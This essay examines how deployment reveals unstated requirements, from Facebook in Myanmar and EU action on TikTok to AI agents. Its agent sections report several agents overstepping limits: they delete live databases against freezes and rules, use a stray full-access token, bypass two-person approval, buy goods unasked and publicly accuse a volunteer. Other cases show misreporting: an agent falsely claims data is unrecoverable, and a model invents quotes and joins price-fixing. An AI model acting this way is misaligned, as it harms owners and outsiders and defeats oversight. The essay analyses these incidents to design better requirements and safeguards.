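In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of mass violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that there was enough information to investigate and prosecute senior military officials for genocide. Facebook, which people had used to spread hatred of the Rohingya, commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a consultancy. For its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people.

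BSR concluded that Facebook and its content rules assumed conditions, such as freedom of speech and the rule of law, that did not hold in Myanmar. More ordinary assumptions failed too. People usually shared a post by copying and pasting its text, so moderators who deleted the original could leave many copies online. Shop owners set up accounts for people who bought phones, and some used the passwords to extort money from these customers. According to Gizmodo, Facebook also blamed some of its difficulties on the fact that Myanmar had not adopted Unicode, the international standard for encoding text.

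The people BSR consulted considered Facebook's content rules largely adequate but wanted the company to enforce them. Much of the failure in Myanmar therefore involved breaches of existing rules rather than a missing rule.

Facebook had too few people who could read posts in Burmese. Rio's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* cites a Reuters report that the company hired its first moderator for Burmese in 2013, had four in 2015, and had only "dozens" by April 2018. One job advertisement for a Myanmar specialist listed Burmese as "ideal" but not essential. Local groups had no formal way to report an emergency, so they messaged policy staff who did not know the language, could not act on their own authority and worked different hours.

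By August 2018 Facebook had 60 Myanmar language experts reviewing content. In the second quarter of 2018, it found 52 percent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar without waiting for a complaint, up from 13 percent in late 2017. These figures exclude hate speech that Facebook never removed, so they don't measure how much it missed.

The UN mission called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". Its detailed recommendations, reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, include hiring enough moderators who understand the language and its context. It also wanted social media companies to assess the effects on human rights before entering any new market.

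If Facebook's move into Myanmar exposed an unstated requirement, it was probably that a company should be able to read what people post before it runs a network for them. Facebook could meet this requirement in English-speaking countries without thinking about it. No change to the ranking formula could have met it in Myanmar, because it is a requirement on the organisation.

Neither BSR nor the UN mission established how much violence Facebook caused. BSR wrote that posts had been linked to violence but that the relationship was "not fully understood", and the mission called for an independent investigation of it. Amnesty International went further in its *Myanmar* report, concluding that the company's algorithms promoted hateful content and substantially increased the risk of mass violence.

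The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. The pages seemed unrelated, some were devoted to celebrity news and popular culture, and most showed no link to the military. But according to The Daily Star's *Facebook Pages*, investigators found that they belonged to a network with clear ties to the military, and counted 10,485 items containing hate speech. This is strong evidence of an organised campaign, but it does not show how many people saw the posts because of Facebook's ranking, or what they did afterwards.

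Facebook's enforcement is still incomplete. In 2026 Human Rights Myanmar tracked 232 posts that it judged to be hate speech under international standards. Facebook removed 57 percent before anyone in the study reported them, but reporting the rest had almost no effect, according to the Burmese news outlet DVB (2026).

### Risks that companies knew about

Calling these harms discoveries may be too generous to the companies. If managers learn that a product is causing harm and leave it unchanged because a remedy would cost too much, they have accepted a known risk. In that case, deployment has revealed more about their priorities than about gaps in their requirements.

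Facebook's internal documents offer the best evidence for this view. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread far beyond the original poster's friends and followers. Facebook was giving extra prominence to posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. In spring 2020 the company removed this boost for civic and health posts, after early tests found that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. The company did not announce a similar step for political content until August 2021.

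BSR notes that local organisations in Myanmar had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. In August 2018, a Facebook product manager admitted that "we have been too slow" (quoted in Laursen, 2018). Even if Facebook's managers had not thought of the requirement when people in Myanmar began to use the site, they had years to act on it before the violence of 2017.

Even if Facebook accepted the risk of more anger in 2020, it may not have foreseen that risk in January 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that the company predicted the change would reduce time on the site and traffic to publishers, and went ahead anyway. They do not report any prediction that political parties would become more negative. James Barnes, a former employee, told them that the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

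Companies do sometimes put a new requirement first, as YouTube did when it accepted fewer views. But Zuckerberg already knew about the problem when he answered Stepanov, so interviewing more users would not have changed his answer. Someone would have had to persuade or force him to accept less engagement.

### The EU's duty to assess risks first

The European Union has used its Digital Services Act to put such pressure on the largest online platforms. They must assess the "systemic" risks that their services create, such as harm to users' health, and take effective steps to reduce them. A platform must also assess any new feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks, and send a report to the European Commission, the EU's executive, before launching it. The report gives investigators a dated record of what the company expected, which makes it easier to tell whether the company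 accepted a risk or failed to foresee it.

TikTok Lite, a separate version of the video app TikTok, was an early test of this duty. It launched in France and Spain in April 2024 with a rewards programme that gave users points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends. The Commission was concerned that the programme might be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch.

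On 22 April the European Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the TikTok Lite Rewards programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. On 5 August the Commission accepted TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and made that promise legally binding (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

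The risk of addiction was fairly obvious because the programme paid people to keep using the app, and someone assessing the programme before launch would probably have raised it. But the case ended without a finding that the programme had made anyone addicted. It also provides no evidence of how well such assessments uncover less obvious harms, because TikTok had not submitted one.

The Commission has since turned to TikTok's main app. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that features such as infinite scrolling broke the law by encouraging compulsive use. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports these findings and TikTok's response that they were "categorically false". In July the Commission issued further preliminary findings, on the protection of minors.

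On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against the recommender behind TikTok's "For You" feed. It objected that someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the Commission accuses TikTok of breaching its duties to assess and reduce this risk.

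The Commission says TikTok identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but did not analyse them properly or introduce adequate safeguards (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). If the Commission is right, TikTok knew about at least part of the risk, and having to write it down was not enough to make the company deal with it.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. YouTube found that people regret some of what they watch, which partly supports moving away from viewing time, although YouTube still uses it as one signal among several. The Twitter experiment offers some support for using stated preferences, because the feed built from them contained less anger, sadness and anxiety. But a teenager with an eating disorder might ask for weight-loss videos,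 and a feed that followed this preference would still harm them. TikTok would therefore need a separate rule about such videos, much as YouTube needed one for false information that viewers enjoyed.

TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives users direct control over what they see. The company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual revenue (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

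## What have language-model agents revealed in real workplaces?

Language-model agents get their goals in ordinary prose rather than a ranking formula. Prose can express far more than a count of clicks, but people writing instructions tend to leave out what a human colleague would take for granted. Some well-known failures occurred in situations that the agent's instructions did not cover, while in others the agent did something it had already been told not to do.

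### A shop in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic let one of its AI models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and described it in *Project Vend*. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the chat platform Slack. Staff nicknamed the model Claudius.

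The published part of the agent's instructions told it to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It also said that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero and should not order far more than the shelves could hold. It did not mention discounts, minimum prices or the law.

The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, so it sold many at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away. It offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. When one employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

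The goal of making a profit already ruled out selling below cost, so those sales did not reveal a new requirement. The instructions lacked a procedure for meeting that goal, such as checking the cost before quoting a price. Discounts are harder to classify, because some raise profits by attracting customers and Anthropic may never have decided how generous a new shop should be. But a standing discount for nearly everyone clearly conflicts with the profit goal.

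Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. Granting a reasonable request in a chat usually harms nobody, but in the shop, pleasing the customer conflicted with protecting the owner's money. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that spring because the model had become too agreeable in a similar way.

### What the second phase changed

*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes what happened after Anthropic switched to newer models, rewrote the instructions and added tools. The stock list now showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and Claudius could browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before placing an order. The prompt also required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic, and weeks with a loss largely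 disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among its most effective changes.

Claudius also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and giveaways halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The number of discounts was therefore a poor measure of how much money the shop was giving away, and Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite its manager.

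The models, tools and prompts all changed during the same period, and customers had also grown tired of haggling, so the results cannot show how much the better instructions contributed.

New problems appeared as the old ones eased. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and had no authority to hire anyone.

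Anthropic surely wanted its shop to obey the law from the beginning. But adding "obey the law" to the prompt might not have prevented the onion contract, because neither agent recognised it as illegal. The job offer is a better example of an unstated requirement. Many shop managers are allowed to hire people, and only Anthropic could say that this one wasn't allowed to.

These customers were unusual. Anthropic's staff tried to make Claudius misbehave from the start, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven agent-run machines, all in the offices of AI companies or similar firms. The failures show what determined customers can talk an agent into, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary customers would do the same.

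A more capable model had different faults. In 2026 Andon Labs had three newer models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and joined price-fixing schemes. It also refunded customers only $8.54 over six runs. It wrote that price-fixing could violate US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

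Claudius had given up profit to please its customers, whereas Opus 5 dealt unfairly to make more money. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would lead us to expect this from an agent that pursues its stated goal more effectively. However, nobody lost real money in the simulation, and a model may treat a simulated business more like a game.

### Three deletions of live data

Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted live data belonging to three small businesses. The agents had different instructions, although the incidents sound alike.

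| | Replit | Terraform | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of deletion | July 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
| Relevant instructions | Make no changes without permission | Work out which resources are new duplicates and which are live | Never guess; run no destructive git commands unless asked |
| Main failure | Disobeyed rule | False assumption | Disobeyed rule, plus an unstated limit on credentials |
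| Data recovered? | Yes | Yes, after 24 hours | Yes, by 27 April |

**Replit.** Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware quotes his directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

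The agent disobeyed a rule that Lemkin had already stated plainly, so the deletion revealed no new requirement. It did reveal SaaStr's false assumption that the app's test and live versions used separate databases. Replit then made that separation automatic, and its chief executive wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

A smaller requirement, that an agent admit when it doesn't know whether data is recoverable, may have been unstated. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Anyone in Lemkin's position would want the agent to admit that it didn't know, but few would think to write this down beforehand.

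Alexey Grigorev runs an online course platform and was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up another website. He published an account of what happened, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, in March 2026. Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure, keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had changed computers and left this file behind, so Terraform began to build everything again.

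Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to work out which resources were new and which were live, so that he could delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one. It then said it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than its previous method. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

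Grigorev mentions no rule against this command. He could have stopped it but let it run because he believed the inventory listed only the duplicates. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. But the case reveals an unstated requirement that an agent should point out when it replaces the file that determines what a destructive command will delete. Grigorev did not notice the swap and would probably not have allowed the command if he had.

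He takes the blame. The agent had advised him to keep the two websites' infrastructure separate, and he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

**PocketOS.** Car-rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage their bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the command. This deleted the live database within nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

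Crane asked the agent to explain its actions and published the answer as a written confession. Such explanations are weak evidence of why an agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible story afterward, and Replit's agent had been wrong about something as simple as a backup. They are better evidence of which rules the agent had, because its owner can check those. Crane writes that the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's standard prompt and PocketOS's own project rules.

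The agent broke one rule, never to guess, when it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The other rule was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the command to Railway did not involve it. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes the agent as ignoring a ban on destructive commands, but the ban the agent quoted covered only git. A careful reader could still have inferred that the rule's author would also object to deleting a database.

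Neither rule covered the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete a database. The unstated requirement is that an agent should use a credential only for its intended purpose, and should ask before using one it finds by chance. Most people already apply this rule to physical keys. A decorator who finds the key to a safe knows not to open the safe, even if nobody has mentioned it.

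Crane did not know that the token could delete anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's report on the incident, Abdelwahab explains that the token had access to Crane's whole account. Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token did not make clear which kind to choose.

Railway had also given users 48 hours to undo deleting a volume from the dashboard, but the same command sent by a program took effect at once. Its documentation already described deletions by programs as permanent, and the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) records that another customer had lost a volume this way eleven days earlier. Abdelwahab makes explicit the design's assumption that a person who runs a command knows why they are running it. An agent instead works from its own interpretation of a task. Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo period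 to deletions by programs.

### Patterns in 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents, whose entries summarise media reports. They searched these for 98 named products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its sources and excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, it had caused no failure, or the failure did not arise between an agent and people, which left 695 incidents.

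They also read 280 of the records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest contain a similar proportion, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones.

Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include chatbots and image generators, so they sorted the incidents by autonomy. In 453 incidents, a person took part in each step. In the other 242, the agent led, and people only delegated, approved or observed. They also identified 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could involve several.

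| Kind of failure | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | What changes with more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | People also mistake whose authority it has |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | Unsourced material goes straight into use |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | Users lose sight of whole stretches of work |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Users must set limits before work starts |
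| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | The agent takes extra actions, not just extra liberties with its output |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | Later steps build on the error |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | The agent finishes before anyone can react |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | Actions pile up while users try to stop them |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Users must reverse an action, not correct an answer |
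| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | Decisions move away from the goal over time |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | Old permissions allow new actions |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | People stop supervising the work |

The largest group is **boundary violation**, with 261 incidents in which an agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. Agents with less autonomy usually overstepped in the output they produced. An Asian student asked an image generator to make her photograph look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Her unstated requirement that it keep her skin and eye color was like the objection to dice.

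Wang and colleagues describe two patterns that appear when agents have more autonomy. In an *unrequested action*, the agent acts when the user asked only for information. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In *task overreach*, the agent acts on people or matters outside the request. One coding agent submitted a change to a software project, and a volunteer rejected the change because an AI had written it. The agent then researched the volunteer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Wang and colleagues give no separate counts for the two patterns.

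Boundary violations account for about 38 percent of the incidents in this collection at each level of autonomy, but greater autonomy changed what people could do about them. The student could discard the picture, but the journalist had already paid for the eggs. People saw a problem but had no time to stop it in 22 percent of the higher-autonomy incidents and about 1 percent of the others.

Not all of the 261 cases involve unstated requirements. In one, a Snapchat chatbot falsely denied having access to a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. The categories also do not distinguish missing rules from disobeyed ones. Wang and colleagues use Replit to illustrate insufficient control and PocketOS to illustrate the lack of time to intervene.

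### The bias of press records

Incident collections favour dramatic failures because journalists rarely write about an agent that formats a report badly or makes a mistake that a colleague quickly catches. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. Their incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the higher-autonomy cases come from the later years, so some of the apparent effects of autonomy may reflect newer products or changes in what reporters found interesting. For these reasons, they do not treat the counts as failure rates.

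Records can also exaggerate the harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs another incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The entry on Grigorev, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, does not mention that Amazon's cloud division restored his database a day later. The PocketOS entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, also omits the recovery, which Crane confirmed on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

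For someone looking for unstated requirements, the worst distortion in news coverage is probably how it describes the rules. An agent ignoring safety rules makes a better headline than an agent breaking one rule and finding a gap in another, so the coverage may leave out the gap.

### Why agents expose more than chatbots

A chatbot's answer usually changes nothing until a person acts on it. If a developer at PocketOS had asked a chatbot how to fix the mismatched credentials and it had suggested deleting the volume, the developer would probably have checked what the volume contained first. People who carry out each step themselves apply requirements they have never put into words, so those requirements can stay unwritten without causing trouble. When an agent carries out the steps, somebody has to write the requirements down, build them into the tools, or trust the agent to infer them. Researchers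 have begun to test how well agents can do this.

Agents also come across files, accounts and people that the user never mentioned, much as Alice's robot came across lava. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while testing what it could do in the booking system, and could not restore their place. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user, so they had no chance to tell the agent anything.

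An agent with a person's permissions can bypass rules that work well for people. Amazon requires two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025 an engineer assigned a bug to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which inherited the engineer's elevated access and could bypass the second approval. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Amazon had already stated the approval requirement, but its safeguard relied on the assumption that a person would be using the engineer's access.

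Asking a person to approve each action helps only if they can see what it will affect. Grigorev found the agent's proposal reasonable because it did not list what the command would delete. An agent can also break a ban written in its prompt. Wang and colleagues describe such a ban as a request that the agent weighs against others, and Crane came to the same conclusion after losing his database.

Replit and Railway both responded by changing their systems rather than relying on better-worded instructions. A 48-hour delay protects data whether an agent disobeys a rule or nobody thought to write one. It would not have restored the gym member's place once the waiting list had moved, or undone an accusation people had already read. When an agent can affect outsiders irreversibly, its owners have to set its limits before it starts work.

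## How much can be elicited before deployment?

Developers can set limits in advance only on behaviour that somebody has thought about. They can learn much of what users already know by asking them, watching them and showing them early versions. They can also work out on paper how a system might go wrong. It is much less clear how often these methods find a requirement that nobody has noticed yet, because the usual tests of elicitation cannot measure this.

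### Asking, watching and showing

Most teams start by talking to people. Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021), in *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, interviewed 24 practitioners from 12 Swedish IT companies, who relied mainly on meetings and workshops except in small projects. They also cite surveys in Austria and Brazil in which practitioners ranked incomplete or hidden requirements as their top problem, so talking to people evidently misses many requirements.

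In an **interview**, an analyst asks people to describe their work and follows up on exceptions and unclear words. Interviews can uncover requirements that people recall when asked, but they often miss unknown knowns, such as habits that people no longer notice. They also require someone to interview. The companies in the Swedish study often involved customers, but less so when building for an open market.

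Watching people at work helps uncover requirements they follow out of habit, because an observer can notice and ask about steps they would leave out if describing the job. But the observer sees only what happens during the visit, in the workplace as it is now. For example, a week observing a hospital ward without robots won't reveal that a confused patient might follow one. People may also work differently when someone is watching.

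A **prototype** is a rough early version that people can react to. It can reveal requirements that people form only when they see a case. The company with the delivery robot could have asked someone to wheel a trolley with a loudspeaker round a ward for an afternoon, and someone would probably have objected to the first announcement in a shared room. The trial has to take place on the ward, because the same announcement would sound helpful in a meeting room.

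### What ship surveyors left out

DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, illustrates what developers don't learn from talking with users. It was replacing the software that its about 1,000 surveyors use to plan inspections and report faults. The developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, then tested new versions with them over video calls every two or three months. Sporsem and colleagues interviewed nine developers, managers and surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours following surveyors at work, including aboard ships.

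On board, surveyors often had to wait, for example while the crew checked a tank for dangerous gas. They used these short breaks to record faults. DNV's app required too many taps for that, so the surveyors took photographs or wrote notes by hand. They had not explained this in interviews, where they made their work sound simpler and more uniform than it was.

Other gaps were easier to put into words. DNV's old checklists marked new items in red, but a later system dropped the marking, so surveyors had to search the menus for what had changed. DNV also added a chat function, hoping to store surveyors' solutions to difficult problems for others to use, but surveyors used it for simple matters and telephoned each other about the difficult ones.

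Surveyors did not mention some of what they knew because they thought it had nothing to do with software. They depend on the captain and crew to open hatches and stop maintenance work, so they begin by planning the day together over coffee on the bridge, often around the surveyor's laptop. The developers did not know that the captain would be looking at their screens too. One developer had never been on a tanker, and the team had repeatedly asked to visit a ship.

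Sporsem and colleagues conclude that even a week in the field may be worthwhile. But they did not count how many requirements each technique found, and they acknowledge that many researchers think no technique beats a structured interview. The app and the chat function were also already in use, so the team was partly observing the results of an earlier deployment. Fieldwork before the app existed could have revealed the short breaks, but not how many taps were too many.

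### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google tested an AI system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. During the testing, its researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and the results could take ten weeks. The AI system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes and had been more than 90 percent accurate in the laboratory.

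Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the images in the clinics, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image too poor to judge reliably. But nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. If the system rejected a patient's image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

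Refusing a doubtful image is sensible, and harmless in a laboratory, but in Thailand a patient could lose a day's work because of it. The failure involved a false environment assumption that clinics would produce images like those used in training, and arguably also an unstated requirement that the system should not send people on needless journeys.

The two problems had different remedies. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the trial's procedure so that a specialist reviewed each refused image and the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The images were no better, but patients made fewer unnecessary trips. Google's later *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* addresses the false assumption by saying that training data should reflect the variety of the real world, including differences in quality.

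The needless journeys would not have shown up in accuracy figures. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, so it performed its main task about as well in the field as in the laboratory.

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights. This is persuasive for the lighting and the internet connections, which anyone could have discovered in a single visit. Google could have estimated the rejection rate by collecting photographs from the clinics and running them through the system without showing anyone the results. The needless journeys were harder to foresee because the engineers knew that the system would refuse some images and the nurses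 knew what a referral meant for a patient, but no one knew both.

### Asking what could obstruct a goal

Obstacle analysis is a systematic way to find conditions that would defeat a goal, and to change or add requirements to deal with them. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (1998) set out methods for it in *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering*. It is useful because people tend to describe an ideal system and fail to anticipate what could go wrong with it, as Cailliau and van Lamsweerde explain in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*.

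If G is a goal and W is what the team knows about the world, then a condition O is an **obstacle** when

W, O ⊢ not G

and O could actually happen, given W. The team can find obstacles by writing down the opposite of the goal and working backwards.

Suppose the hospital's goal is that when the robot brings urgent blood to a ward, a nurse takes it within three minutes.

1. **Negate the goal.** The robot has arrived, three minutes have passed, and no nurse has taken the blood.
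2. **List what the goal depends on.** A nurse can take the blood only if they know it has arrived, are free to come, and can open the compartment. The failure of any one of these is an obstacle.
3. **Go back another step.** At night, nurses know that the robot has arrived only if they hear it. They can't hear it if they are all behind closed doors.
4. **Check and assess.** A nurse confirms that the two people on night duty are sometimes both in a side room, turning a patient. If this happens on one delivery in 50, and the ward has 300 such deliveries a year, blood will stand unnoticed about six times a year.
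5. **Resolve.** The robot could also send a message to the nurses' pagers. The hospital could have a porter bring the blood instead, or it could relax the goal to five minutes.

A louder announcement would also solve the problem, but it would obstruct the goal of letting patients sleep. The analysis has therefore revealed a conflict between priorities before deployment. The pager message also has obstacles, such as a flat battery, so the team has to repeat the analysis until the remaining obstacles are rare or mild enough.

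The list of obstacles is complete if the goal follows from W whenever none of them occurs. But W includes only what the team knows, so a list that meets this test can still miss obstacles. An engineer who had never seen a night shift would probably have left the closed doors out of W, and obstacle analysis would not have added them. The method therefore works best after interviews or fieldwork.

The method also depends on the goals it starts from. In this example, everyone already wanted the blood to arrive quickly, and from that goal the analysis produced a missing rule for the machine. It would never have produced the rule about medical privacy, because announcing a patient's medication doesn't obstruct a delivery. If someone had listed "only the people caring for a patient learn what medication the patient is taking" as a goal, the analysis would have identified a visitor within earshot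 as an obstacle almost at once.

### Starting from harm

Hazard analysis avoids some of this dependence by starting from harms that the team wants to prevent. One well-known form is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It covers accidents in which every part works as intended, as well as those in which something breaks.

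The team first lists losses it cannot accept, such as an injury to a patient or a leak of medical information, and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. In the hospital, staff give orders to the robot's software, the software commands the wheels and the loudspeaker, and the sensors send information back. Next, the team considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the command to announce a parcel's contents, it might write:

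| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | Urgent blood stands unnoticed in a corridor |
| The software gives it when it does harm | The robot names a patient's medication in a shared room |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot speaks before the nurse arrives, so only visitors hear |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot repeats itself until someone taps "received" |

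Finally, the team works out how each case could arise. The robot might name the medication because its map does not distinguish shared rooms from private ones.

The second row contains the privacy rule. To fill it in, the developers would have had to consider when an announcement might do harm, which they never did. But the table provides only the question, and an engineer who has never worked on a ward might write "wakes a patient" and stop there. If nobody has listed an information leak as a loss, the method gives the engineer no reason to look further.

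STPA is well suited to finding conflicts between rules that are reasonable on their own, like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall. A team that worked through the command "drive on after stopping" would have had a good chance of asking about a bus loading children.

For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 covers harm from a vehicle that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers can redesign the vehicle to handle the known hazardous scenarios or keep it away from them. They search for the unknown ones, often called "unknown unsafe", through expert analysis, simulation and driving on real roads. The police traffic break on Interstate 280 may have been an unknown hazardous scenario for Waymo. Because engineers can't list what they haven't found,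 the standard's goal is an acceptably low remaining risk rather than a complete list of hazards.

The search mainly exposes false assumptions about roads, since everyone already wants cars not to hit people. It is less likely to reveal unstated requirements unrelated to safety, because a car that behaves offensively without endangering anyone passes the test.

### Language models as interviewers

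Fieldwork and workshops take up skilled people's time, so researchers have started to test whether language models can conduct interviews before a project begins. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oracle, draws on the records of a real project in which an engineer spent four months building a system that turns plain-English questions into database queries. From those records, the researchers listed 17 requirements, such as delivering 90 percent of answers within 15 seconds, and six questions that the customer had never settled.

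A language model played the customer and could consult this list. It opened with a short request that left out 14, 16 or all 17 of the requirements, and 15 models each interviewed it 30 times. At the end of each conversation, the interviewer wrote a document setting out the requirements. Across all 450 conversations, the opening requests left out a total of 7,050 requirements, and the documents correctly included 4,227 of them, or 60 percent.

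| | Correct in the final document | Missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The customer disclosed it | 3,248 | 874 |
| The customer did not disclose it | 979 | 1,949 |

Most of the failures concern facts that never came up. But the interviewers also lost 874 facts that the customer had told them, 21 percent of everything it disclosed. In one conversation, Grok 4.7 recovered 82 percent of the facts but left out the limits on response time, which were needed to judge whether the finished system was acceptable. The customer checked each document line by line and corrected errors, but that kind of check cannot restore a requirement missing from the document.

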